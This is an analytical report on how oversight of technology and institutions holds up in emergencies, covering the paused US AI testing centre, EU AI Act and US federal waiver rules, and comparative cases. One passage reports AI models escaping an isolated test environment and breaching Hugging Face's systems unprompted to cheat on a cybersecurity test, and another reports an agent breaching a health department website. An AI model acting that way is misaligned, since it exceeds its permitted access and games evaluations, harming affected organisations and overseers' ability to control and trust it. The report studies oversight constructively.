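The halt to publication was only partial. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated the Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. The same month, it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese model carried out jointly with the British institute. Officials had evidently either exempted Chinese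 models or relaxed the instruction.

Reports in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research are therefore slightly too broad. The centre also still publishes guidance on testing methods, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft advice about measuring how much AI increases what people can do. But a hospital or a bank cannot learn from this guidance whether a particular model is safe to use.

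### The case for secrecy and for working with the White House

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed report on a gap in a model's safeguards could help an attacker, as could the vulnerability assessments that banks gave the OCC. According to Gizmodo, officials worried that attackers could use models such as Mythos to hack or to develop biological weapons. The NSA has experts and intelligence on foreign hackers that a small civilian centre lacks, and much of that intelligence is classified. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model if they know their competitors will not read about it.

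The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends the order as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models. A short confidential look may well be more useful than a public report published after release, if the government has enough time and staff to act on what it learns.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, before the June order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

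Transformer's account of the export controls supports the argument for a closer relationship with the president. The centre had tested the model, but people elsewhere made the decision. Supporters quoted by ABC News also think being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. There is a precedent in Britain, where the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That institute seems to have more influence across government than the American centre does.

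### Critics in both parties

In a letter on 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that the government should protect critical systems. But he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that published findings help other researchers and warn companies away from unsafe Chinese models, and he mentioned CAISI's earlier report on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

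Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, raised a related concern in a letter of 13 August, released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cited reports that it had stopped publishing such findings. The key findings it released on GLM-5.2 cover the model's capabilities, safeguards and security but not censorship, which is consistent with his complaint. Security concerns do not explain this omission well, because a report on propaganda seems unlikely to help a hacker.

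Khanna also asked why the White House had ousted both Burns and Chris Fall. Elsewhere in the letter, he wrote that Fall had resigned. Other accounts also say Fall resigned, but why he did so remains unclear.

Other members of Congress wanted more predictable oversight of developers. In early August a group of senators, including the Democrat Mark Warner, asked for a clear public framework to replace case-by-case restrictions (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They were writing mainly about the export controls on Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that they accepted the security concerns might be real but argued that opaque or improvised decisions can still do harm. The Republican senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury about oversight of models that developers have not released. One such model, from OpenAI, had got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction, and was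 identified as responsible only after several days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

In November ABC News reported that White House officials had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The article gives no example of this, but outsiders would struggle to notice it while the results stay unpublished. The informal arrangement makes it even harder to notice, because no document shows who may delay or change a report.

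Being close to the White House and keeping results secret are riskier together than separately. CAISSI currently neither publishes its results nor answers to a director with a fixed term. Publishing would leave a record for others to check even if the centre advised the president, and a fixed-term director would help it resist pressure even if its results stayed secret.

The July assessments suggest a workable compromise on secrecy. NIST reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. It published these findings even though nobody can recall or repair every copy of the model. An American developer that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weakness before the findings are made public. The centre could then publish the overall result a few weeks later and withhold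 the details that would help an attacker. Leading unclassified evaluations is still part of the centre's job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

No law sets out the centre's duties, so most changes to it don't need approval from Congress or a court. Transformer reported in the summer that a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write those duties into law and raise the centre's budget to $20 million. A broader draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million. A legal mandate would make the centre harder to sideline, but would not by itself oblige anyone to follow the centre's advice.

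### What the emergencies caused

The table separates the effects of the funding lapses from decisions that the administration could have made differently.

| Change | Began | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| NIST suspended its face recognition tests | October 2025 | Funding lapse |
| NIST laid off fewer than 40 people | October 2025 | Policy choice during a lapse |
| CISA lost about a third of its staff for good | 2025 | Policy choice |
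| CISA stopped security assessments and exercises | February 2026 | Funding lapse |
| CISA had to wait for Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Unclear |
| The testing centre lost Burns as its head | April 2026 | Policy choice |
| The centre paused its public reports | June 2026 | Policy choice in response to a security alarm |
| The centre's officials began answering to the White House | Autumn 2026 | Policy choice, partly in response to the alarm |

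The war made CISA's existing losses more dangerous but took nothing more away from the agency, so it does not appear in the last column. A funding lapse results from a political dispute, but once one begins, the law gives an agency's managers little discretion. The administration had more discretion than they did, as it showed in April by finding money for salaries two months into the lapse.

The alarm over Mythos was a real reason to review what the government published. But Britain's institute studied the same models, and its findings continued to appear in developers' safety documents. The comparison is imperfect, because the British institute does not have to weigh publication against American intelligence secrets, but it suggests that the alarm did not make a general halt necessary. The alarm is an even weaker explanation for Burns's removal, since it gave the government more reason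 to want an expert in charge.

The pause in publication was supposed to last while officials put the June order into effect. The order's 60-day deadline for the new testing process passed on 1 August. In November, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not answer the network's specific questions about it.

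## Emergency exemptions in AI rules

Officials stopped the American testing centre's public reports by issuing an instruction with no published end date. Legislators can instead specify in advance which safety rules people may skip in an emergency, for how long, and who decides. The European Union's AI Act contains several emergency exemptions of this kind. The US budget office's AI rules for federal agencies allow waivers that can serve the same purpose, although agencies can also use them without an emergency.

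Armed forces mostly don't need emergency exemptions or waivers. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes military AI, and the American rules exclude AI that is part of a national security system. Both exclusions also apply in peacetime, so nobody has to justify them when a war starts or give them up when it ends. The targeting software used in the Iran war therefore presumably needed no waiver.

### Using a high-risk system before its assessment

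The AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include many biometric systems and AI that keeps certain products safe. The requirements cover areas such as risk management, training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets these requirements. Some providers may do the assessment themselves, while others need an outside body to do it.

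Article 46 allows an organisation to start using a system while the assessment continues, if its country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on the market, gives permission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, the authority can agree for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. No government has to declare an emergency first. The permission covers only that country and lasts for a "limited period" while the provider completes the assessment.

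Under Article 46, the authority must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, but it can do so with less proof. This is sensible but would be difficult in practice, because the authority would have to decide within days what a full assessment takes months to establish, perhaps while many of its staff are sick.

Police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission and request it "without undue delay", during or after the use. This applies if public security urgently requires it or if there is a specific and imminent threat to life. If the market surveillance authority refuses permission, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

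The European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), left Article 46 and the military exclusion unchanged. They postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because countries were late in setting up their national authorities, including those that would decide on exemptions. Article 46 has still applied since August 2026, because it is in a different section of the same chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows. For now, it has almost nothing to exempt anyone from, and there is no record of its use to judge it by.

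### Live face recognition before a court has agreed

The AI Act generally bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. An example is comparing the faces of people walking past a camera with a watch list. The text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* permits it for a few purposes. Police may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find someone suspected of certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

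Police normally need permission from a court or an independent authority beforehand. In an urgent case they can start first, but they must ask within 24 hours. That deadline applies only to the request, so the cameras can keep running for longer while the court or authority decides. If it refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data and results, according to the official explanation of the rule reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Nobody may use the match alone to make a decision that harms a person legally.

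### A triage tool in an epidemic

Suppose an epidemic reaches a European country in March 2028. The country's health authority wants to use new software that ranks callers waiting for an ambulance, but the conformity assessment will take another eight months.

The health authority would have to find out whether the software is a medical device. If it is, Article 46 does not apply, and only the exemptions in medical device law are available. If the provider put the same model on the market before 2 December 2027, a public body could generally use it until 2 August 2030 without meeting the requirements or needing an exemption, unless the design changed significantly.

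In this example, the software is high-risk, new and not a medical device. After concluding from the provider's documents that the software meets the requirements, the market surveillance authority gives permission on 5 March and tells the European Commission and the other member states the same day. They have 15 days to object. If nobody does, the law treats the permission as justified. The ambulance service doesn't have to wait, so at 2,000 calls a day the software will have ranked 30,000 callers by the end of the 15 days.

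If another country objects on the last day, the Commission must start consulting both sides without delay and then decide whether the permission was justified, but Article 46 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission takes 60 days, the software could rank another 120,000 callers before the authority has to withdraw its permission.

An objection is also unlikely during an epidemic that has spread across Europe. If each of the 27 member states permits two such tools in the same month, each country receives 52 notices from the others while the officials who should read them are dealing with the epidemic at home. If they don't object, they may have agreed, or they may not have read the notices.

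The health authority could not use the faster procedure itself, which is open only to police and civil protection authorities. If a civil protection authority ran the ambulance service, it could start using the software on 1 March and request authorisation afterwards. But a refusal would come too late for people who had already waited for an ambulance. The results would then have to be discarded, which would stop anyone from relying on them again but might also destroy the evidence of which callers the software had ranked too low. Article 46 has no provision for keeping a copy for investigators.

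It also doesn't set a maximum length for the permission. If the assessment takes 18 months instead of eight, the software can stay in use throughout unless someone withdraws the permission. Even a correct decision on 5 March could go out of date, because the provider's documents would describe tests on calls from before the epidemic. Hospitals' sepsis alerts had the same problem in 2020.

### Waivers in US federal agencies

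The American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum requires agencies to apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices are testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. For military systems, the memorandum refers to other policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

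Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An emergency could easily meet either test. An agency that has just lost half its staff could argue that a full impact assessment would stop it from paying benefits, though a busy agency could make a similar argument in an ordinary year.

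The officer has to report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and, where the law allows, publish a summary with the reasons. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires agencies to include waivers in their reports on AI use. Nobody outside the agency has to approve a waiver. The officer who grants it also decides each year whether to keep it, and is responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

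The Biden administration's rules already allowed waivers, and the new memorandum kept the process, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. A separate exemption lets a pilot of limited size and length skip the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still follow them where practicable.

The table compares the European exemptions with the American waiver.

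| | Urgent live identification (EU, Article 5) | Early use with permission (EU, Article 46) | Urgent early use (EU, Article 46) | Waiver (US, M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Urgent need, for a permitted purpose | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or health | Urgent public security need or imminent threat to life | Practice would raise overall risk or block critical work |
| Who decides | Police, then a court or independent authority | Market surveillance authority | Police or civil protection, then market surveillance authority | Agency's chief AI officer |
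| Time limit | Request within 24 hours | "Limited period", no maximum | Request "without undue delay" | None, but yearly certification |
| Duties that remain | No harmful legal decision based on the match alone | System must meet the requirements, and assessment continues | Must seek permission, which requires the system to comply | All practices not waived |
| Later review | Refusal ends use and deletes data | Commission and other states have 15 days to object | Refusal ends use and discards results | Same officer, yearly; OMB gets a report |
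| Publication | Yearly totals from the Commission | Article 46 requires none | Article 46 requires none | Summary with reasons, where lawful |

The European exemptions involve someone outside the organisation that wants to use the system, but the public may never learn of an exemption under Article 46. The American waiver doesn't require an outsider's agreement, though the public should see a summary.

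### How agencies have avoided the rules without waivers

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document search tool at the Los Alamos laboratory from independent review. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver, and the listing mentions no emergency.

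The low number of waivers does not show that agencies were following the rules, because some agencies reclassified their systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two tools at its Oak Ridge laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Some of these changes may well have been right. The Oak Ridge tools were general office assistants from Microsoft, which may play little part in decisions about anyone's rights.

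The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline, more than 50 days into the funding lapse that also affected CISA. It published its updated list in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared this list with the January version. The border agency had downgraded a tool that checks travellers' identities without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier text about safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency had moved a licence plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although the department said the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The agency also deleted the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".

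M-25-21 requires agencies to publish their reasons when they decide that a system on its list of presumed high-impact uses does not qualify. The border agency's reasons were not in the inventory, though it may have published them elsewhere. To waive a required practice, an agency must write a risk assessment, report to OMB, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Calling the system a pilot takes much less work. The waiver's safeguards may have made it less attractive than the alternatives, though FedScoop did not report why officials made these changes.

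### The argument over exemptions and expiry dates

The main argument for emergency exemptions is that waiting can cost lives. If the ambulance software works and would save one life a day, an eight-month assessment costs about 240 lives. But if it ranks callers badly, using it early could cost more lives than waiting. Suppose bad software would cost two lives a day. Early use then saves lives on average only if the software is more than twice as likely to work as to fail:

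chance it works × 1 > chance it fails × 2

The software has to have a better than two-in-three chance of working. Testing it on a few hundred of that week's calls might take only a day or two and could change the estimate of that chance considerably. An exemption is therefore much easier to defend if it postpones most of the paperwork but keeps a short test on current data. Article 46 comes close by requiring the authority to judge whether the system complies, but it does not require a new test.

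Another argument for exemptions is that officials who have no lawful way to act quickly will break the rule and hide it. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross accepted that officials will sometimes break the law in a crisis. But Gross argued that it can be better for them to do so openly and ask the public to approve afterwards than for legislators to write broad exemptions, which tend to outlive the crisis and become normal. The urgent procedure in Article 46 is partly similar, since the police act first and then risk a refusal.

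Gross's proposal depends on officials admitting what they have done, and Homeland Security's record is not encouraging. Its updated list dated a translation tool for immigration interviews to June 2025, a year before the department publicly listed the tool as in use. This record also weakens the argument for a lawful route, since agencies already had one and often chose something less visible.

Critics of exemptions worry that the triggers are vague. "Exceptional reasons of public security" could describe a terrorist attack or a large football tournament. More precise wording helps only partly. For example, the live identification rule also covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of terrorism, which a government could say its capital always faces.

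Another worry is that temporary exemptions will become permanent. Bruce Ackerman proposed a remedy for the powers governments take after terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Emergency powers would lapse every two months unless the legislature renewed them, and each renewal would need a larger majority, rising from 60% to 70% and then 80%. A minority could eventually block renewal, so the government would have to keep persuading its opponents that the danger was real.

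Requiring an exemption to be renewed is a weak safeguard if each renewal is no harder to get than the last. Under American law a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one declared over the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 every year for more than four decades. A waiver under M-25-21 has a similar weakness, because the same person grants and renews it. An exemption with no end date can also last for years, as the FDA's emergency authorisations for COVID-19 devices have.

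A fixed date can arrive while the emergency is still keeping reviewers away. The authority then has to switch off a system that may be helping people or extend the exemption without a review. Homeland Security's deadline fell during its funding lapse. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known the date for a year. That is fair, but people subject to the department's tools between April and July still could not tell from the public list which safeguards were in place.

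Who can carry out the later review depends on how widespread the emergency is. If a flood or cyberattack disables one country's regulator, officials elsewhere in Europe can still read its notice and object within 15 days. In a pandemic, regulators across Europe would probably all be short of staff during those 15 days.

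## What the cases share and where they differ

No European authority has had much reason to use Article 46 yet, so nobody knows how that exemption would work in practice. The other cases have a record to compare. The table separates weaknesses in oversight that existed before the emergency, oversight that the emergency removed, and oversight that somebody chose to give up.

| Case | Already weak | Lost in the emergency | Waived or dropped by choice | Replacement | Recovery |
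|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA factory inspections, 2020 | Too few investigators | Access to foreign factories | Inspections not judged critical | Records requests, foreign regulators' reports | Total still 36% below 2019 in fiscal 2023 |
| IAEA inspections, 2020 | Little on record | Commercial flights, surprise visits | Nothing, though it postponed some visits | Charter flights, existing seals and cameras | Caught up in 2021 |
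| IAEA in Iran, from June 2025 | Little at the known plants | Access to bombed sites | Nothing | Nothing at those sites | None there by November 2026 |
| Social media moderation, 2020 | Classifiers in less common languages | Reviewers | Most Facebook appeals, review of some reports | Classifiers | Partial by mid-May, still incomplete in November |
| Hospital prediction tools, 2020 | Weak or untested models | Data like those the models learned from, nurses' time | Some FDA rules for devices | Nurses' complaints, a hospital committee | Michigan stopped its sepsis alerts within four weeks |
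| Federal Reserve examinations, 2020 | Fewer supervisors for growing banks | On-site work | Most regular examinations | Calls, banks' own figures | Resumed after 12 weeks |
| Michigan fraud findings, after the 2008 crisis | Poor collection of penalties | Money | Human review | Software | Reviewers back after 22 months, old cases took 24 more |
| SEPA, 2020 | Backups that one attack could reach | Records, emergency plans | Nothing on record | Staff memory, bank statements | From 24 hours to never, depending on the service |
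| OCC, 2025 | Long-standing organisational faults | Banks' willingness to send files | Nothing | Examiners inside banks | Common policy in July 2026 |
| Minab, 2026 | Wrong target record, cuts to civilian-protection staff | Probably attention | Software alerts, according to CNN's sources | Nothing known | Findings unpublished in late November |
| NIST face recognition tests, 2025 | Recent closure for an upgrade | Staff and money | Nothing | Nothing | Shutdown ended after 43 days |
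| CISA, 2026 | A third of staff already gone | Two thirds of the rest | Nothing | Some industries' own arrangements | Staff recalled after two months, most prevention still on hold |
| US AI testing centre, 2026 | Small budget, no permanent head | Nothing directly | Public reports | Classified tests led by other agencies | Two reports in July, little since |

Oversight can recover before an emergency ends or long after it, depending on what the agency lost. The Fed resumed regular examinations in the middle of the pandemic because it still had its examiners and let them work remotely. The FDA still had a large shortfall long after the borders reopened, because by then it lacked experienced people. A manager can reverse a postponement in a day, and employees waiting at home can return within weeks. But new drug investigators take years to train, and nobody can recreate SEPA's missing pollution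 readings.

### How the losses happened

Staff shortages played a part in most of the cases, but for different reasons. NIST and CISA sent staff home when their funding ran out, while social media companies sent workers home to protect them from infection. The FDA lost investigators to jobs with less travel, and the Pentagon deliberately cut its civilian-protection teams.

The FDA lost access when borders closed, the IAEA when Iran refused entry, and the OCC when banks stopped sending files. The OCC coped fairly well because it already had examiners inside the largest banks. The IAEA likewise already had seals and cameras in nuclear plants in 2020. Substitutes set up beforehand generally did better than improvised ones like the FDA's video tours.

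Invalid data can mislead people who are present and working normally. COVID-19 changed hospital patients so much that what the sepsis model had learned about fever no longer held, and payment relief made it harder for banks to tell from their records which borrowers were in trouble. The bad data at Minab and in Michigan's fraud cases had other causes. In both, people who reviewed the case again often still got it wrong because they relied on the same faulty record or calculation. More reviewers working in the same way would have made little difference.

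The need for oversight often rose as the capacity for it fell. CISA had a skeleton staff when pro-Iranian hackers became more active, nurses in 24 hospitals received more alerts even though there were fewer patients, and social media reviewers went home just as people began to post more. At Michigan's unemployment agency this happened more slowly, with budget cuts following mass unemployment. The FDA's backlog, by contrast, grew mostly because the agency did fewer inspections.

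Waived rules stay suspended until somebody decides to restore them. The Fed ended its pause after 12 weeks, while most of the FDA's relaxed device policies lasted until November 2023. Secrecy makes delays in restoring rules harder to challenge, because outsiders don't know what information they lack. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings on Minab, the American testing centre has published few assessments since June, and the OCC at first made its breach sound minor.

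In social media moderation and Michigan's fraud cases, software replaced the people who had checked it, so its errors became harder to count just when they probably increased. Reports of 20-second checks in Gaza describe a milder version, in which an officer still approves each target but adds little. In the Michigan hospital and Minab cases, people instead overruled the software. The hospital probably had good reason to stop its alerts, but the commanders, if CNN's sources are right, bypassed a correct warning. A rule of always trusting people over software, or software over people, would have failed in one of these two cases.

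### Which losses the emergencies caused

To claim that an emergency caused a loss is to claim that the oversight would have continued without it. A comparable organisation that escaped the emergency gives a rough estimate. Suppose a regulator's checks fall from 1,000 to 400 in the year of a flood. A similar regulator in a dry region goes from 1,000 to 850, because both had their budgets cut. The flood then explains about 450 of the 600 missing checks:

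(1,000 − 400) − (1,000 − 850) = 450

The estimate is only as good as the assumption that the two would otherwise have followed the same course.

Social media moderation in 2020 is the clearest case of an emergency causing a loss of oversight. The companies had working review teams and sent them home within days of each other because of the virus. But the pandemic does not explain why Facebook largely stopped offering appeals, since YouTube put extra staff on them.

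The nuclear inspectors, who kept travelling, provide a rougher check on the FDA, because the two agencies had different equipment and legal powers.

At CISA, the funding lapse overlapped with earlier cuts. Of every nine people who worked there in early 2025, two were at work during the lapse. The cuts alone would have left six, and the lapse alone would have left three if the same share of staff had stayed on duty. The lapse therefore reduced staffing more, but most of that effect ended when people came back in April. The cuts made the staff on duty during the war a third smaller and were still in force afterwards.

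The record that labelled the Minab school as military was about a decade out of date when the war began, so the war can't have caused that error, but it could have made commanders less willing to stop and correct it. Because the pace of strikes slowed after the first day, the targeting software's logs could be used to test this. If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence on the first day but acted on them in the slower weeks, haste is the likely explanation. If they bypassed just as many later, haste probably had little to do with it.

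The effect of the 2025 staff cuts is harder to test, because the natural comparison would be a command that kept its civilian-harm team while fighting a war of similar size. For Michigan's fraud findings, researchers could compare states with different levels of debt after 2008 and see whether the most indebted were the most likely to drop human review.

### The case that crises strengthen oversight

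An emergency can also lead to stronger oversight once its worst months have passed. In ordinary times, oversight competes with everything else for money and attention, and the organisations under scrutiny often resist it, but a disaster can overcome that resistance within weeks.

Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event, a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984. Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes or threatens harm, mostly to one area or group, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security around the world.

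*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that governments are too divided to agree on binding international rules for AI in ordinary times, but that a crisis could briefly make agreement possible. It points out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

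The study looks at three other crises in detail. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments tightened capital rules and set up the Financial Stability Board. A scoring system now automatically puts the most important banks under heavier supervision, so nobody has to argue for it bank by bank. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts and led to few or no lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

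Chatham House attributes the success after 2008 to four conditions. The harm hit all the major economies at once, capable institutions already existed, experts understood the cause, and a few authorities could act quickly. Three crises are enough to suggest such conditions but hardly enough to establish them. The gains can also wear off. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Fed partly blamed looser rules and its own less assertive supervision since 2018, a decade after the crisis.

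The optimistic and pessimistic views are connected because reform depends on existing institutions, which a crisis can damage. If an emergency drives out a regulator's experienced staff or destroys its records, later reformers have less to build on. Crises are therefore most likely to strengthen oversight where somebody limited this damage in the first months.

Attention doesn't guarantee reform either. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of five diseases in the *New York Times* and the Congressional Record from 1995 to the summer of 2020, and COVID-19 had the largest effect on both. Congress passed eleven laws in response by August 2020. These laws funded relief, testing and care or made existing programmes more flexible, but none was designed to prevent the next pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues expected reform to come later. They also warn that a new law is not proof of learning, because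 many such laws only add money to existing programmes.

Between March and June 2020, Congress held three series of votes, all on COVID-19, and put off its other legislation until late in the year. A regulator that needed a new power that spring for a reason unrelated to the pandemic would have had to wait.

### The response to the AI incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face breach had escaped an isolated test environment. They escaped and carried out the breach to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The think tank CNAS (2026) called this the first publicly known incident of its kind. The incident comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, argues that it exposed deep flaws in the AI companies' security and in the structures that regulate those companies.

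Unlike a pandemic or a shutdown, the incident didn't keep any regulator from working, so politicians could respond at once. Two days after the disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Passing laws has been much slower. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing on 30 September at which senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify.

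By early December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the toughest, partly because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about two years after OpenAI's disclosure.

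Voluntary commitments came sooner. In September six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline before its auditor has examined any models. The auditors will also struggle because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

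Australia plans to go further. In November it announced that it would set up an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks, report incidents and let third parties evaluate their models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

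These gains need the same causal test as the losses. California passed its law on the most advanced AI models well before OpenAI's disclosure, since the law was about a year old when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined it in November. New York and Illinois have also enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators could evidently act without a crisis, so some of what followed the incidents might have happened anyway. The speed of the first bill and Australia's stated reason are better evidence that the incidents mattered.

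Judged by Chatham House's conditions, the prospects for international rules look modest. The cause was fairly clear, but the harm fell on a few organisations rather than on all the major powers, and some senators already think restraint would help a rival. The American testing centre, an obvious institution to build on, had a small budget and no permanent director. Further incidents could still change this. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that single events seldom open the way to new policy, but that experience of repeated events does so more often.

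### Whether timing reconciles the two views

Both views could be right if oversight weakens during the acute phase of a crisis and strengthens afterwards. Michigan's fraud cases roughly fit this pattern, because public criticism eventually forced the unemployment agency to bring back human review. The OCC breach roughly fits too. Bank regulators promised afterwards to tell banks about future breaches, although the same agreement gave banks more control over what examiners could keep.

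Several cases don't fit the pattern. The FDA's shortage of investigators got worse after the pause. The Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff before the war with Iran. Officials stopped the American testing centre's public reports while they put a new testing process into effect, so the gain and the loss came at the same time. In Iran, the two sides disagree about whether the acute phase is over.

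A crisis can also strengthen oversight in one field and weaken it in another. The attacks of September 2001 improved airport security. But *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?* (2008), an article that Birkland co-wrote, found that the national focus on homeland security after the attacks reduced attention to natural hazards. This eroded the government's ability to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005.

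Public attention may also take a long time to recover. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the pandemic, and found significantly less interest in the last two groups. With only six storms per period, a single destructive one could shift the result. But if the finding holds, a long emergency could weaken the effect of the next focusing event, even after the emergency has ended.

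What happens to oversight may depend more on whom a crisis affects than on how much time has passed. The pandemic and the funding lapses left overseers unable to do their work, and oversight shrank. The AI incidents embarrassed the companies under oversight, and politicians quickly proposed new oversight powers. In the Minab strike, the armed forces were overseeing themselves. Their officers would have to publish findings that would embarrass the institution, and nine months after the strike they had not done so.

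## What oversight would need to keep working in an emergency

A law setting a deadline for publishing the Minab findings would have required the Pentagon to explain any delay. Many of the other failures had similar remedies, which are easy to arrange before an emergency but very hard to improvise during one.

### What to settle in advance

Every overseer needs a short list of functions that must continue in an emergency. Officials should rank functions by the harm that would result if they stopped, including those whose absence nobody would notice at first, such as the routine pollution checks of the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA). For a deployed AI system, the list might include reviewing a random sample of outputs, keeping logs, hearing appeals and being able to switch the system off. Each function needs a named person and a deputy. SEPA lost its emergency plans in the 2020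 cyberattack, so overseers should keep a copy of the list on paper or on a separate machine.

Each system also needs a minimum level of oversight. Michigan ran MiDAS for 22 months with no human review of most fraud findings, and a binding minimum would have forced the agency to slow down or stop much sooner. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly proposes that when a model outgrows its safeguards, either the safeguards must improve or the model's use must shrink to what they can cover. This rule also makes sense in an emergency, when the safeguards weaken while the model stays the same.

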